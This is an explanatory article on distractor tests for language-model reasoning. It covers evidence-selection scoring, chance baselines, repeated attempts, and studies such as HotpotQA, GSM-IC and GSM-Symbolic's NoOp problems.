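# Testing reasoning in language models with distractors and repeated evidence selection

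## What the test consists of and what it is meant to show

A distractor test measures how well a language model answers a question when much of the text it is given is irrelevant. The tester gives the model a question and a pool of sentences or documents, only a few of which support the answer. The tester then varies how many irrelevant items there are, or how closely they resemble the question, to try to find out whether the model works out the answer from the relevant text or picks text that merely resembles the question.

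Much of the practical interest comes from retrieval-augmented generation, a common setup in which a search system fetches documents and a language model uses them to answer. Search results usually include documents that seem relevant but don't help answer the question, so a model that is easily misled by them is a problem in such a system. No single standard benchmark covers the whole subject. Researchers have mostly studied varying levels of noise, evidence selection and repeated attempts separately.

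### A small example

One example pairs the question "What colour is the boat that Mara's brother sails?" with a pool of eight sentences. The question has five content words: colour, boat, Mara, brother and sails.

| Sentence in the pool | Role | Question words it shares |
|---|---|---|
| Tomas is the only son of Mara's parents. | gold | 1 |
| The only vessel Tomas takes out is the Heron. | gold | 0 |
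| The Heron is green from bow to stern. | gold | 0 |
| The brother of Mara's neighbour sails a red boat. | hard distractor | 4 |
| The colour of the boat that Mara sails is blue. | hard distractor | 4 |
| The Kestrel lies next to the Heron and is white from bow to stern. | hard distractor | 0 |
| Rye bread keeps longer than wheat bread. | random distractor | 0 |
| The village library closes at noon on Fridays. | random distractor | 0 |

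The eight sentences form the evidence pool. The three that jointly support the answer are the gold evidence, and the other five are distractors. Someone who works the puzzle out reasons that Tomas must be the brother, that his vessel is the Heron, and that the Heron is green, then picks the three gold sentences and answers "green".

A keyword matcher ranks the sentences by the number of question words they contain. If it has to pick three, it picks the sentences about the neighbour's brother, Mara's own boat, and Mara's parents, and it answers "red" or "blue". One of these is a gold sentence, but the matcher picks it only because it contains Mara's name.

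### Kinds of distractor

A random distractor comes from unrelated text, like the one about rye bread. A hard distractor resembles the question or the gold evidence without supporting the answer. The sentence about the Kestrel is also a hard distractor because it copies the wording of a gold sentence, though it shares nothing with the question. A reader who has correctly reached the Heron could still select it by mistake.

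Studies build hard distractors in different ways. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) fetched Wikipedia passages with BM25, which ranks passages by the words they share with a query, and had a language model discard any that contained the answer. They also used "easy" distractors, which repeated a filler line about green grass and blue sky. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) had a language model write hard distractors for eleven existing benchmarks, and compared them with random documents, random chat histories and a clean condition. "Hard" describes how a distractor was made, and hard distractors don't always lower scores the most. On MultihopRAG, one of the eleven benchmarks, DeepSeek-R1 scored 70.0 on clean input, 63.3 with hard distractors and 41.0 with random documents.

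Some distractors mention a wrong answer without asserting it. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) lists passages that give a different answer for a hypothetical situation, deny a wrong answer, or offer one with a disclaimer. In the puzzle, these might be "Had Mara's brother bought the Kestrel, he would sail a white boat", "It is a myth that Mara's brother sails a yellow boat" and "Mara's brother may sail a yellow boat, but nobody is sure". They count as hard distractors even though a careful reader can dismiss all of them.

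A false document differs from an irrelevant one because it states a wrong answer, such as "Mara's brother sails a yellow boat." Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared the effects of the two on 500 trivia questions. They mixed up to five evidence passages with five added ones, shuffled the pool, and had the model Mistral-7B answer from the first five. It got 71.4% right when the added passages came from other questions and 41.6% when they supported a plausible wrong answer.

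That gap is large, but it isn't clear evidence about reasoning, because a false document tests judgement about sources at least as much as inference. Adding the sentence about the yellow boat makes the pool contradict itself, so a model that reasons flawlessly from what it reads can reach both "green" and "yellow". It then has to choose which sentence to reject.

### Three ways to set the noise level

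The noise level is the amount of distracting material. The simplest way to raise it is to add items and let the text get longer. *AdaGATE* (Guo, Wang and Wang, 2026) doubled each pool of passages from 10 to 20 by adding passages from other questions and damaged copies of the original ones.

Another way is to replace items while keeping the total length fixed. Gao and colleagues filled a fixed-length context with distractors and varied the share that were hard. In the puzzle, the tester would replace the library with another boat.

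The tester can also make the distractors more similar to the question without changing their number or length. "A baker in another town sails a red boat" shares two content words with the puzzle's question. "Mara's neighbour sails a red boat" shares three, and "The brother of Mara's neighbour sails a red boat" shares four.

Different ways of adding noise to a test are not interchangeable. Adding items also makes the input longer, and length alone can lower accuracy. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put padding between the evidence and the question. With problems padded to 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the evidence and question exactly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, yet its accuracy dropped by 24.2%. Scores also fell when the padding was blank space, and even when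 the researchers masked the padding so that the model could not attend to it. With up to 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o never lost more than 8.5 points on any of four tasks, while Claude 3.5 lost 67.6 points on one of them. Blank space contains no keywords to match, so surface matching cannot explain these losses.

Even when the total length is held fixed, the number of documents can raise or lower scores. In *More Documents, Same Length*, Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) started from questions that each came with 20 Wikipedia paragraphs. They removed distractors step by step and lengthened the remaining paragraphs with text from the same articles to keep the total length the same. When the distractors were on related topics, most models did 5 to 10% better with fewer documents, though the Qwen2 models hardly changed. When the distractors were random paragraphs, the larger models did better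 with more of them.

Related distractors can lower accuracy more than random ones, though the difference may be small. In *MUDDLE*, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) asked 270 questions about long documents and surrounded each source document with either related or random documents of about the same length. GPT-5-mini answered 76.3% correctly from the source alone, 74.8% with four random documents added and 70.7% with four related ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash's accuracy barely changed.

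Gao and colleagues compared the effects of context length and distractor similarity. They cut a context from about 131,000 tokens to 27,000 in steps, removing hard distractors in one series and random distractors in the other. Accuracy rose about equally in both series until the context reached 47,000 tokens, so the gain came from the shorter text. The results differed only at the end, when hard distractors made up 3% of one context and 97% of the other. A report that accuracy fell "as noise increased" therefore means little unless the reader knows which of the three settings the tester changed.

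### Rounds, and the two things to score

A round is one attempt at choosing evidence or answering. Most tests allow a single round. In some, the model is told that it was wrong and can try again. In others, the system can look for missing evidence on its own before it answers. Guo and colleagues include an example of this last kind, SEAL-RAG, a program that checks which facts are still missing and searches for them. It answered 62.0% of questions correctly with one pass of checking and searching, and 68.5% with three.

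Extra rounds also help a model that is only guessing. The puzzle's pool names only four colours, so a model that tries a new colour each time it is told "wrong" will reach the correct answer, "green", by the fourth round without understanding anything. The chance level, which is the score random choice would earn, must therefore account for the number of rounds.

The tester can score the answer, the chosen evidence, or both. For the answer, testers check for an exact match with the reference, count shared words, or ask another language model to judge. For the evidence there are three standard figures:

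- precision = gold items chosen ÷ all items chosen
- recall = gold items chosen ÷ all gold items
- evidence F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Evidence F1 is the harmonic mean of evidence precision and recall, and it is low whenever either of them is low. In the puzzle, the solver scores 1 on all three measures. The keyword matcher chose three sentences, one of them gold, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 1/3. A model that picks only two of the gold sentences has precision 1, recall 2/3 and F1 0.8. A model that submits the whole pool has precision 3/8 and recall 1, for an F1 of about 0.55. This is higher than the keyword matcher's F1, so a middling score doesn't prove that a model read selectively.

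Two methods can have similar answer scores but select very different evidence. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, SEAL-RAG with three repair passes answered 68.5% of questions correctly, and a method called Adaptive-k answered 69.0%. But SEAL-RAG supplied about one document per question, with precision near 0.81 and recall near 0.42, while Adaptive-k supplied 8.6 documents on average, with precision 0.28 and recall 0.82.

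### The reasoning behind the test

A shortcut is a surface cue, such as shared words, that yields the right answer without the intended inference. On ordinary questions, the sentence that holds the answer tends to repeat the words of the question, so a model can often answer correctly using either a shortcut or real inference, and a good score doesn't show which it used. The tester therefore adds distractors that carry the same cue but don't change the correct answer. These should mislead a model that relies on the cue and have no effect on one that makes the intended inference.

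Distractors must contain the cue without affecting the answer. A distractor about rye bread lacks the cue, so a model that only matches keywords passes a test made up of such distractors. A distractor about the yellow boat contains the cue but also affects the answer, so a model that does infer may fail.

Testable definitions of "inference" and "pattern matching" describe patterns of response. A model shows inference when its answer changes with what the gold evidence implies and stays the same when only the surrounding text changes. If the Heron is repainted black, the answer should become "black"; if the neighbour's brother is added, the answer should stay as it was. A model shows pattern matching when its answer follows the surface cue. Its answer doesn't change when the Heron is repainted, because the Heron shares no word with the question, but it switches to the neighbour's brother when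 he is added.

Other patterns are possible besides these two. A model may guess. It may remember the answer from its training data. To check for this, Levy and colleagues also asked their questions with no documents attached, and scores were close to zero, so memory did not explain their results. A model may also reason correctly on a short text but fail on a long one, as in the padding experiments. Or it may use shared words to make a shortlist and then reason properly over it. Given these possibilities, a model's being distracted does not by itself show that it does not reason.

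Wrong answers help show how a model failed, even though they all lose the same mark. A model that answers "red" has probably followed the information about the neighbour's brother, while one that says it cannot tell has failed in some other way.

### Where the design came from

The best-known early version is in Jia and Liang's *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017). It used SQuAD, a reading test in which the answer to each question is a stretch of text in a Wikipedia paragraph. A program replaced names, numbers and adjectives in the question with similar terms or opposites, invented a fake answer of the right type, and turned the result into a statement. Crowd workers fixed the grammar and removed sentences that contradicted the true answer. The program then added a sentence to the end of the paragraph. For example, one question asked which quarterback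 was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the correct answer was John Elway. After the program added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV," a leading system changed its answer from John Elway to Jeff Dean.

Across sixteen systems, the average F1 score, computed on the words of the answer, fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Part of that fall comes from the procedure, which tried up to five sentences on each system and kept the one that lowered the score most. When one sentence was chosen at random, the average still fell steeply, to about 47, while human scores fell only from 92.6 to 89.2.

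The individual errors are better evidence of word matching than the averages are. Jia and Liang examined four of the systems and found that in 96.6% of the cases where a system went from right to wrong, it took its answer from the added sentence. The systems were also misled less often on short questions, where changing one word removes much of the overlap between the question and the added sentence. Jia and Liang called the weakness "overstability", meaning that the systems treated two sentences as the same when a small change had altered the meaning.

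Training one system on paragraphs with added distractor sentences raised its score on the test from 34.8 to 70.4. The retrained system scored 39.2 on a version that put the added sentence at the front of the paragraph and used different fake answers. It had mostly learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers, so a high score on a distractor test can itself come from a shortcut.

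*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) made distractors a regular part of a large benchmark and added a score for evidence. It contains about 113,000 questions, most of which require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. In its distractor setting, the model receives the two gold paragraphs shuffled with eight others. A search selects those eight by the words and word pairs they share with the question, giving rare ones more weight. Crowd workers marked the sentences that support each answer, so the evidence score can show when a model answers correctly but selects the wrong support.

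To catch that, Yang and colleagues defined a joint score. They multiply the precision of the answer by the precision of the evidence, do the same for recall, and compute F1 from the two products. If the keyword matcher in the boat puzzle guessed "green" by luck, its answer would score 1 and its joint F1 would be 1/3. In the distractor setting, their baseline model scored an answer F1 of 59.0 and an evidence F1 of 66.6, but a joint F1 of 41.4. It got the answer exactly right 45.5% of the time, and both the answer and the full set of supporting sentences exactly right 12.0% of the time.

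HotpotQA's distractor setting has one noise level and allows one attempt per question. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) later used three increasing levels of noise: the gold sentences alone, the gold sentences with 15 to 20 distractors, and a whole corpus.

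## What guessing, word matching and inference each predict

Adding distractors lowers the score of a model that picks at random, and it can also lower the score of one that reads well. To interpret a drop, a tester must first work out how far the score would have fallen with no change in ability. The tester can calculate this for random guessing, and can measure it for surface matching by running a word-matching program on the same questions.

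### Guessing a set of sentences

Suppose that a pool of n items contains g gold ones, and that a model picks s items at random. Then:

- expected precision = g/n
- expected recall = s/n
- expected evidence F1 = 2sg ÷ (n(s + g))
- probability of picking exactly the gold set, when s = g, is 1 ÷ C(n, g)

C(n, g) is the number of sets of g items that can be chosen from a pool of n. The figures below are for four gold items and four random picks.

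| Pool size | Expected precision | At least one gold item | Exact gold set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50% | 98.6% | 1 in 70 |
| 16 | 25% | 72.8% | 1 in 1,820 |
| 32 | 12.5% | 43.1% | 1 in 35,960 |

Random guessing almost never produces the exact set, but exact-set scoring gives zero to a model that finds three of the four gold items. Precision and F1 give partial credit, so random guesses score higher. Expected F1 for random guessing also rises with the number of items picked, so a guessing model does best by submitting the whole pool. With four gold items among eight, that scores 0.67, against 0.50 for four random picks. If models may choose how many items to submit, the whole-pool score is the appropriate baseline.

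In the boat puzzle, three random picks have an expected precision of 3/8, so the keyword matcher's 1/3 was slightly worse than blind guessing.

To compare scores across pool sizes, testers can rescale them so that guessing earns 0 and perfection earns 1:

corrected score = (score − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

Lee and Son (2026) apply this correction to language models in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*. The correction is exact for a model that either identifies the right items or picks at random. If the model identifies them on a share K of the questions, its expected score is K + (1 − K) × chance, and solving for K gives the formula. With K = 0.4 and four gold items, precision would be 70% in a pool of 8, 55% in a pool of 16 and 47.5% in a pool of 32. The raw score therefore drops by 22.5 points between the smallest and largest pools, even though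 K is unchanged.

### Why accuracy can fall when ability stays the same

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception and memory, treats certainty as a matter of degree. This describes test-takers better than a split between knowing and guessing, because most are partly sure of many answers. In the theory, each item in the pool makes an impression of some strength, and the test-taker picks the item with the strongest impression. The strength varies randomly around an average that is higher for the gold item than for the distractors. Sensitivity, written d′, is the difference between the two averages, measured in standard deviations.

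With one gold item among m, the probability of picking it is

P = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^(m−1) dx

Here φ(x − d′) is the probability density for the gold item having strength x, and Φ(x) is the probability that a single distractor is weaker than x. Φ(x) is raised to the power m − 1 because all m − 1 distractors must be weaker, and the integral sums over every possible x. *A revised table of d' for M-alternative forced choice* (Hacker and Ratcliff, 1979) tabulates the results. The calculation assumes that the strengths are independent (R Documentation, *d' for m-alternative Forced-choice*), so five near-copies of one distractor don't count as five independent distractors.

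For d′ = 2, the formula gives:

| Items in the pool | Probability of picking the gold item | Chance | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.1% | 50% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 82.3% | 25% | 0.76 |
| 16 | 59.5% | 6.25% | 0.57 |

Sensitivity is the same in every row. Accuracy falls because each extra distractor is another one that could look better than the gold item. The corrected score also falls, so correcting for guessing doesn't remove the effect of adding distractors.

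Making distractors harder can lower accuracy as much as adding more of them. With one distractor whose average score is only one standard deviation below the gold item's, the probability of choosing the gold item is 76%. With five ordinary distractors, whose averages are two standard deviations below, it is also about 76%. A tester who changes the number and difficulty of the distractors together can't tell from accuracy alone which change mattered.

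Lee and Son's results show how the formula can be useful. They asked models to find the one sentence with a spelling or spacing error in a list of Korean sentences. The same 30 errors appeared in lists of 4 to 100 sentences, and each model saw 1,000 random arrangements for each error at each length. The table below covers the harder of their two sets of distractors. Each prediction uses the d′ that fits a model's score with 4 options to calculate its expected score with 100.

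| Model | Accuracy, 4 options | Predicted, 100 options | Observed, 100 options | Share of answers in the first 20 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 98.8% | 87% | 85.7% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 76% | 71.7% | 16% |
| A.X-4.0 | 89.0% | 46% | 56.6% | 8% |
| HyperCLOVA X Think | 92.6% | 56% | 21.2% | 71% |
| EXAONE 4.0 | 81.2% | 30% | 14.0% | 64% |

The two Gemini models lost little more than a fixed sensitivity predicts. A.X-4.0 did better than its prediction, so the formula is only approximate. HyperCLOVA X and EXAONE fell much further than predicted, so something else must have contributed. The last column suggests that these two models tended to choose an early option when the list became crowded, since most of their answers were in the first 20 places but only about a fifth of the errors were. Lee and Son concluded from tests with padded prompts that the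 main difficulty was choosing among so many similar options rather than the length of the text, although HyperCLOVA X was also sensitive to the padding.

Even a perfect fit would not be evidence of inference, because a program that counts shared words also has a sensitivity and becomes less accurate as the pool grows.

### Chance over several rounds

If one of n items is gold, a guesser that never repeats a wrong pick finds it within r rounds with probability r/n. Over three rounds, its chance of success is 37.5% with 8 items, 18.75% with 16 and 9.4% with 32. So a model whose success rate rises from 12.5% to 37.5% over three rounds with 8 items has only matched this guesser.

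A guesser that forgets its earlier picks does slightly worse, succeeding 33.0%, 17.6% and 9.1% of the time. The probability of at least one success in r independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^r, where p is the probability of success on a single attempt. Researchers who test code-writing models call this quantity pass@k, where k is the number of attempts.

In practice p is unknown, and testers estimate pass@k from a larger number of runs. If c of N runs succeed, the estimate in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) is

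1 − C(N − c, k) ÷ C(N, k)

Pass@k is the share of possible groups of k runs that contain at least one success. With 3 successes in 10 runs, pass@3 is 1 − 35/120, or about 71%.

Pass@k for a whole test is the average over its questions, so it depends on how evenly the model's successes are spread across them. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) compares two models on three problems. The first has success probabilities of 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, and the second has 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. On a single attempt, the first model averages 53% and the second 13%. With 20 attempts, the first averages only 67% and the second 84%, because the first almost never solves its hardest problem. A steep rise over many attempts may therefore mean only that a model had some small chance on every question.

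*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that the pass@k formula requires independent attempts, and a model's attempts are no longer independent once it learns that its last answer was wrong. *Benchmarks and Metrics for Evaluations of Code Generation* (2024) separates independent trials from interactive attempts, in which a user amends the request after each failure. Pass@k is still a useful comparison for rounds with feedback because it estimates how well the model would have done in the same number of attempts without it.

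Testers can also reduce the effect of lucky guesses by requiring a model to answer the same question correctly every time. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks* (2025) calculates that a guesser with five options has about a one in ten million chance of getting a question right ten times out of ten. The same guesser's pass@10, the chance of being right at least once in ten attempts, is 89%.

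When the task is to choose a set, the chance level also depends on how much the feedback reveals. With four gold items among eight, if the tester says only "wrong", a guesser that never repeats a set has a 2/70 (2.9%) probability of finding the right one within two rounds. If the tester marks each chosen item as right or wrong, the guesser can keep the gold items and replace the others with items it hasn't tried, which raises that probability to 16/70 (22.9%).

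### Success after a failure

Testers often judge whether feedback helps by measuring how often a model succeeds in round r after failing in every earlier round. The correct baseline is 1/(n − r + 1), where n is the number of items, because a guesser has already ruled out r − 1 wrong items. With eight items, a guesser's success rate is 12.5% in the first round, 14.3% in the second, 16.7% in the third and 50% in the seventh. The guesser would appear to be learning if every round were compared with 1/8.

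In *A critical experimental study of the classical tactile threshold theory*, Perez, Donoso and Medina (2010) used the same reasoning to study touch. Five people put a finger on a device that vibrated faintly during one of three intervals, then named their first and second choices for which interval it was. Their first choice was right 77.7% of the time. When it was wrong, their second choice was right in 150 of 223 cases (67%), where guessing would give 50%, so they must have felt something even on trials they got wrong. Memory may work differently. In *Evidence for a memory threshold in second-choice recognition memory responses*, Parks and Yonelinas (2009) reported signs that some memories fail completely.

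These people got no feedback between their two choices, and their second choices still beat chance. The forced-choice formula predicts the same result for any test-taker with partial information. With d′ = 2 and four items, a test-taker who moves to the next-strongest item is right 82% of the time on the first try and 73% of the time on the second try after a miss, when chance is 33%. Beating the chance rate of 1/(n − r + 1) therefore shows that the model's original ranking contained useful information, but not that the model used the feedback.

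Language models have given mixed results on this measure. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) found that nearly all the models it tested beat chance on questions they had first got wrong. In *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026), weak models mostly improved only to chance level on one question.

Success rates can also drop after the first round even when feedback does no harm. *A Family of Sequential Item Response Models for Multiple-Choice, Multiple-Attempt Test Items* (Lu, Fowler and Cheng, 2025) gives the example of a trivia question. People who know the fact answer correctly at once, which leaves mostly people who don't know it for the second attempt. Similarly, a model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest from eight items would score 65% in the first round, but only 14% on the remaining questions in the second.

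### Answer-until-correct scoring

Educational testers worked on repeated attempts long before language models existed. In answer-until-correct testing, a student picks an option, learns immediately whether it is right, and keeps choosing until they get it right. According to *Solving measurement problems with an answer-until-correct scoring procedure*, Pressey pointed out in 1950 that this could help students learn, and Brown proposed a way to score it in 1965.

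The number of attempts reveals partial knowledge that a single mark hides. One scoring rule divides the number of wrong options still untried by the total number of wrong options. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) applied this rule to 31 language models, adding a list of the model's earlier wrong choices to each new prompt. On a question with four options, different states of knowledge lead to these results:

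| What the test-taker believes | Right by attempt 1 | Right by attempt 2 | Right by attempt 3 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Has narrowed it down to two | 50% | 100% | 100% | 0.83 |
| Has no idea | 25% | 50% | 75% | 0.50 |
| Is sure of one wrong option and has no idea about the rest | 0% | 33% | 67% | 0.33 |
| Has ruled out the right answer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.00 |

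Ordinary marking gives the last two test-takers zero, though one is more misinformed than the other. Under this rule, unlike ordinary marking, a blind guesser averages 0.50 regardless of the number of options, so a score of 0.6 is close to chance.

Wilcox, in *Bounds on the k out of n Reliability of a Test*, used the pattern of attempts to estimate how many people really know an answer. The model assumes that people who know the answer never slip. It also assumes that everyone else rules out as many wrong options as they can and then guesses at random among the rest, without ever ruling out the right one. Someone left with two or more options is then equally likely to find the right one on the first attempt or on the second. Subtracting one from the other cancels out these people and leaves those who know:

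share who know = share right on the first attempt − share right on the second attempt

Both shares are percentages of everyone who took the test. If 70% answer correctly on the first attempt and another 12% on the second, an estimated 58% know the answer.

The assumptions imply that the share of people who are right can never rise from one attempt to the next, which testers can check. Wilcox found that two of 30 test items didn't fit the model well, and proposed a variant for items on which some people are misinformed.

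Distractor tests are likely to break these assumptions, because a hard distractor is meant to draw people or models away from the right answer. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right on the first try. On the other 40%, it always picks one hard distractor first and the gold item second. The subtraction (60% − 40%) would put its knowledge at 20%, which is far too low. Most of this theory also assumes one right option per question, but these tests usually have more than one gold sentence. *Estimating the validity of a multiple-choice test item having k correct alternatives* (Wilcox, 1985) offers a method for items with several right options.

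Lu and colleagues allow some distractors to be more attractive than others. Their simpler models assume that removing a wrong option after it is picked leaves the relative odds of the remaining options unchanged. If the right answer has a 40% chance of being picked and the distractors have 30%, 20% and 10%, then a test-taker who first picks the 30% option has a 40/70, or 57%, chance of picking the right answer on the next attempt.

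Lu and colleagues consider this reasonable when feedback only indicates whether the last choice was right. It is less safe for a language model that receives a list of its failures, because the list is new text that could affect the next choice. A model may also pick an option it has already tried, so the tester has to decide whether a repeat uses up a round and apply the same rule to the guesser.

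### A word-overlap ranker as the baseline

The keyword matcher from the boat puzzle ranks items by word overlap. With each extra round, it moves further down its list. Its results improve every time, although it learns nothing and its list would be the same without the feedback that it was wrong.

The ranker's probability of success within r rounds is the share of questions whose gold item is in its top r places. For example, if there are 100 questions with eight items each, and the gold item ranks first for 40 questions, second for 25 and third for 15, the ranker scores 40%, 65% and 80% after one, two and three rounds. A guesser scores 12.5%, 25% and 37.5%. In the second round, the ranker succeeds on 25 of the 60 remaining questions, or 42%, compared with 14% by chance. A language model with these results would appear to respond well to feedback.

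The tester should run the word-matching ranker on the same pools and rounds, with the same feedback, and measure how much better the language model does. Many sentences may tie because they share no words with the question, and if the ranker breaks ties by position, its results will depend on the order of the pool. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) avoids this by splitting the credit equally among tied options.

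That work also shows why chance alone is a weak baseline. Chance on its medical questions was 25.0%, but a method that compared a language model's numerical representations of the text, with no training for the task, scored 34.0%. A further check paired questions with options from other questions. A model that uses the question should then fall to chance, so a higher score means that something about the correct options identifies them without the question.

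The ranker's score depends heavily on the distractors, so the tester needs to run it again at each noise level. In the boat puzzle, there are 56 possible sets of three sentences. If the ranker tries them in order of total overlap, and the only feedback is that each set is wrong, it tries at least 36 sets before the gold one. A guesser that never repeats a set needs 28.5 attempts on average. Without the two hard distractors that outrank it, the sentence about Mara's parents would rank first, and the gold set would be among the first ten the ranker tried.

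### Telling the three apart

Guessing and word matching predict definite results. The results of inference are harder to predict because an imperfect reasoner also makes mistakes, but those mistakes should follow from its reasoning.

| What the tester does | Guesser | Word-overlap ranker | Model that infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds random distractors | Falls in line with chance | Hardly changes | Falls a little, from crowding or extra length |
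| Replaces random distractors with ones that repeat the question's words | Doesn't change | Falls sharply, perhaps below chance | Falls a little |
| Replaces random distractors with ones that resemble a gold sentence but share no words with the question | Doesn't change | Hardly changes | May fall, since they fit part of the reasoning |
| Says "wrong" after a failed attempt | Picks any remaining item | Picks the next item on its list | Changes the step that failed |

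Hard distractors can lower the accuracy of both a ranker and a weak reasoner, so telling them apart requires knowing which hard distractors cause the drop. The ranker should often pick the sentence about the neighbour's brother, but it should be no more likely to pick the sentence about the Kestrel than the one about rye bread. A model that picks the Kestrel sentence has probably followed the reasoning as far as the Heron.

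A model's next choice after it is told it was wrong can be just as informative. Suppose a model has to pick one sentence that helps answer the question, and it wrongly picks the one about the neighbour's brother. A guesser might then pick any of the other seven. The ranker will pick the sentence about Mara's own boat, which has the next-highest overlap. A model that corrects its mistake by inference should pick the sentence about Tomas, Mara's actual brother. If it has to submit all three sentences and only the one about the Kestrel is wrong, it should keep the two about Tomas and replace the third.

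A single sensible correction could be luck, so the tester needs to count, over many questions, how often the second choice matches the ranker's next item and how often it repairs the reasoning. If the ranker's next item is also the sensible correction, extra rounds can't distinguish word matching from inference.

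## Experiments with generated problems

When a program writes both the problem and the distractors, a tester can change the number of reasoning steps and the amount of distracting text separately. The program also records the correct answer and the sentences that lead to it, so nobody has to mark them by hand. Researchers developed this design in stages, starting by adding a single distracting sentence to school arithmetic problems.

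### One irrelevant sentence

For *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, and used templates to insert one irrelevant sentence just before the question in each. In one problem, Jeanne has 5 tickets and wants to go on three fairground rides that cost 5, 4 and 4 tickets, and the question is how many more she should buy. The answer is still 8 if the added sentence states that Jeanne's neighbour rides 7 kilometres to the bus station every day, or gives the shoe size of somebody called Jack.

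The templates varied three features of the sentence: whether it was on the problem's topic, whether it mentioned a person from the problem, and whether its number was close in size to the problem's other numbers. The templates produced 58,052 problems, which make up the GSM-IC benchmark.

An OpenAI model of the time, code-davinci-002, solved 95.0% of the 100 original problems when it wrote out its steps first. On a sample of 4,000 problems with an added sentence, it solved 72.4%. It did worse when the added sentence was on topic (63.1%, against 80.7% off topic) or mentioned a person from the problem (68.3% against 76.6%). The size of the number in the sentence mattered less (70.2% against 74.6%). Word matching would produce this pattern, but so would careful reading, because a sentence about the same topic and person is more likely to be relevant.

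The distractors probably caused less than the full 22.6-point drop. Shi and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved. The same prompt scored 60.3% on a broader set of GSM8K problems, so the 95.0% is partly due to this selection, and any rewording might have made the model miss a few problems.

The model solved every version of only 6 of the 100 problems. Even an accurate model would score low on this measure, because each problem had about 40 versions in the sample. A model that got each version right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would solve all 40 versions for just 13% of problems.

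Simple changes recovered much of the loss. The model scored 72.4% without them, 77.8% when told to feel free to ignore irrelevant information, 76.8% when given a worked example that contained an irrelevant sentence, and 88.1% when its final answer was the most common of 20. The model could often solve the problem with the distractor present, but not reliably.

### Clauses that seem relevant

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made the added text harder to dismiss. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with changeable names and numbers, then created a variant called NoOp ("no operation") by adding clauses that look relevant but require no calculation. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The intended answer is 190, but both o1-mini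 and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five and answered 185.

| Model | Accuracy without the clause | Accuracy with the clause |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7% | 54.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data. The models tended to turn any statement with a number into an operation, for example by treating every mention of a discount as a multiplication.

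Critics of the statistics in GSM-Symbolic have mainly questioned not the NoOp result but Mirzadeh and colleagues' finding that scores fall when only the names and numbers change. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated that test on 20 open models and found a statistically significant change in only 8. They did not test the NoOp problems, where the losses are much larger. GPT-4o lost 32 points on those problems, while its scores typically varied by less than 5 points between versions of the test.

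### The dispute over NoOp

The main objection to NoOp is that a sensible reader might think the clause is relevant. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners assume speakers mention things for a reason. The blog post *The grice that damned LLMs* (2024) applied this to the kiwi question. If a well-meaning friend asked it, the listener would infer that the five small kiwis matter, perhaps because a kiwi has to reach a certain size to count.

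This defence works better for some problems than for others. In another example, Liam buys school supplies at stated current prices, and the task is to find what he should pay now. The problem also includes the fact that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview took 10% off and gave $261.90. No reasonable reading leads to that figure, because last year's prices don't affect what Liam pays now.

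The results with worked examples also weaken the defence that the problems are ambiguous. Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight solved NoOp problems in the prompt, each with a solution that ignored the extra clause, which should show a reader what the tester expects. Llama 3 8B did no better with these examples, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. Ambiguity therefore can't fully explain the errors of these two small models, though it may still explain those of stronger models.

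The NoOp results cover 25 models but no people, so the models can't be compared with humans on the same problems. The nearest comparison is in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?* (2024), which used puzzles where the number of workers affects how much they produce. The researchers changed the workers into people walking together, so that the number of people no longer affected the answer. People found the altered puzzles easier, while the models' accuracy fell. In 52.8% of the wrong answers, the models still used the number of people in the calculation. They seem to have followed the familiar wording. The comparison with NoOp is rough because the irrelevant number in these puzzles is part of the situation, whereas NoOp adds an irrelevant remark to the problem.

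Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information also made some children and adults much worse at solving problems, so a drop in a model's score doesn't by itself distinguish it from human reasoners.

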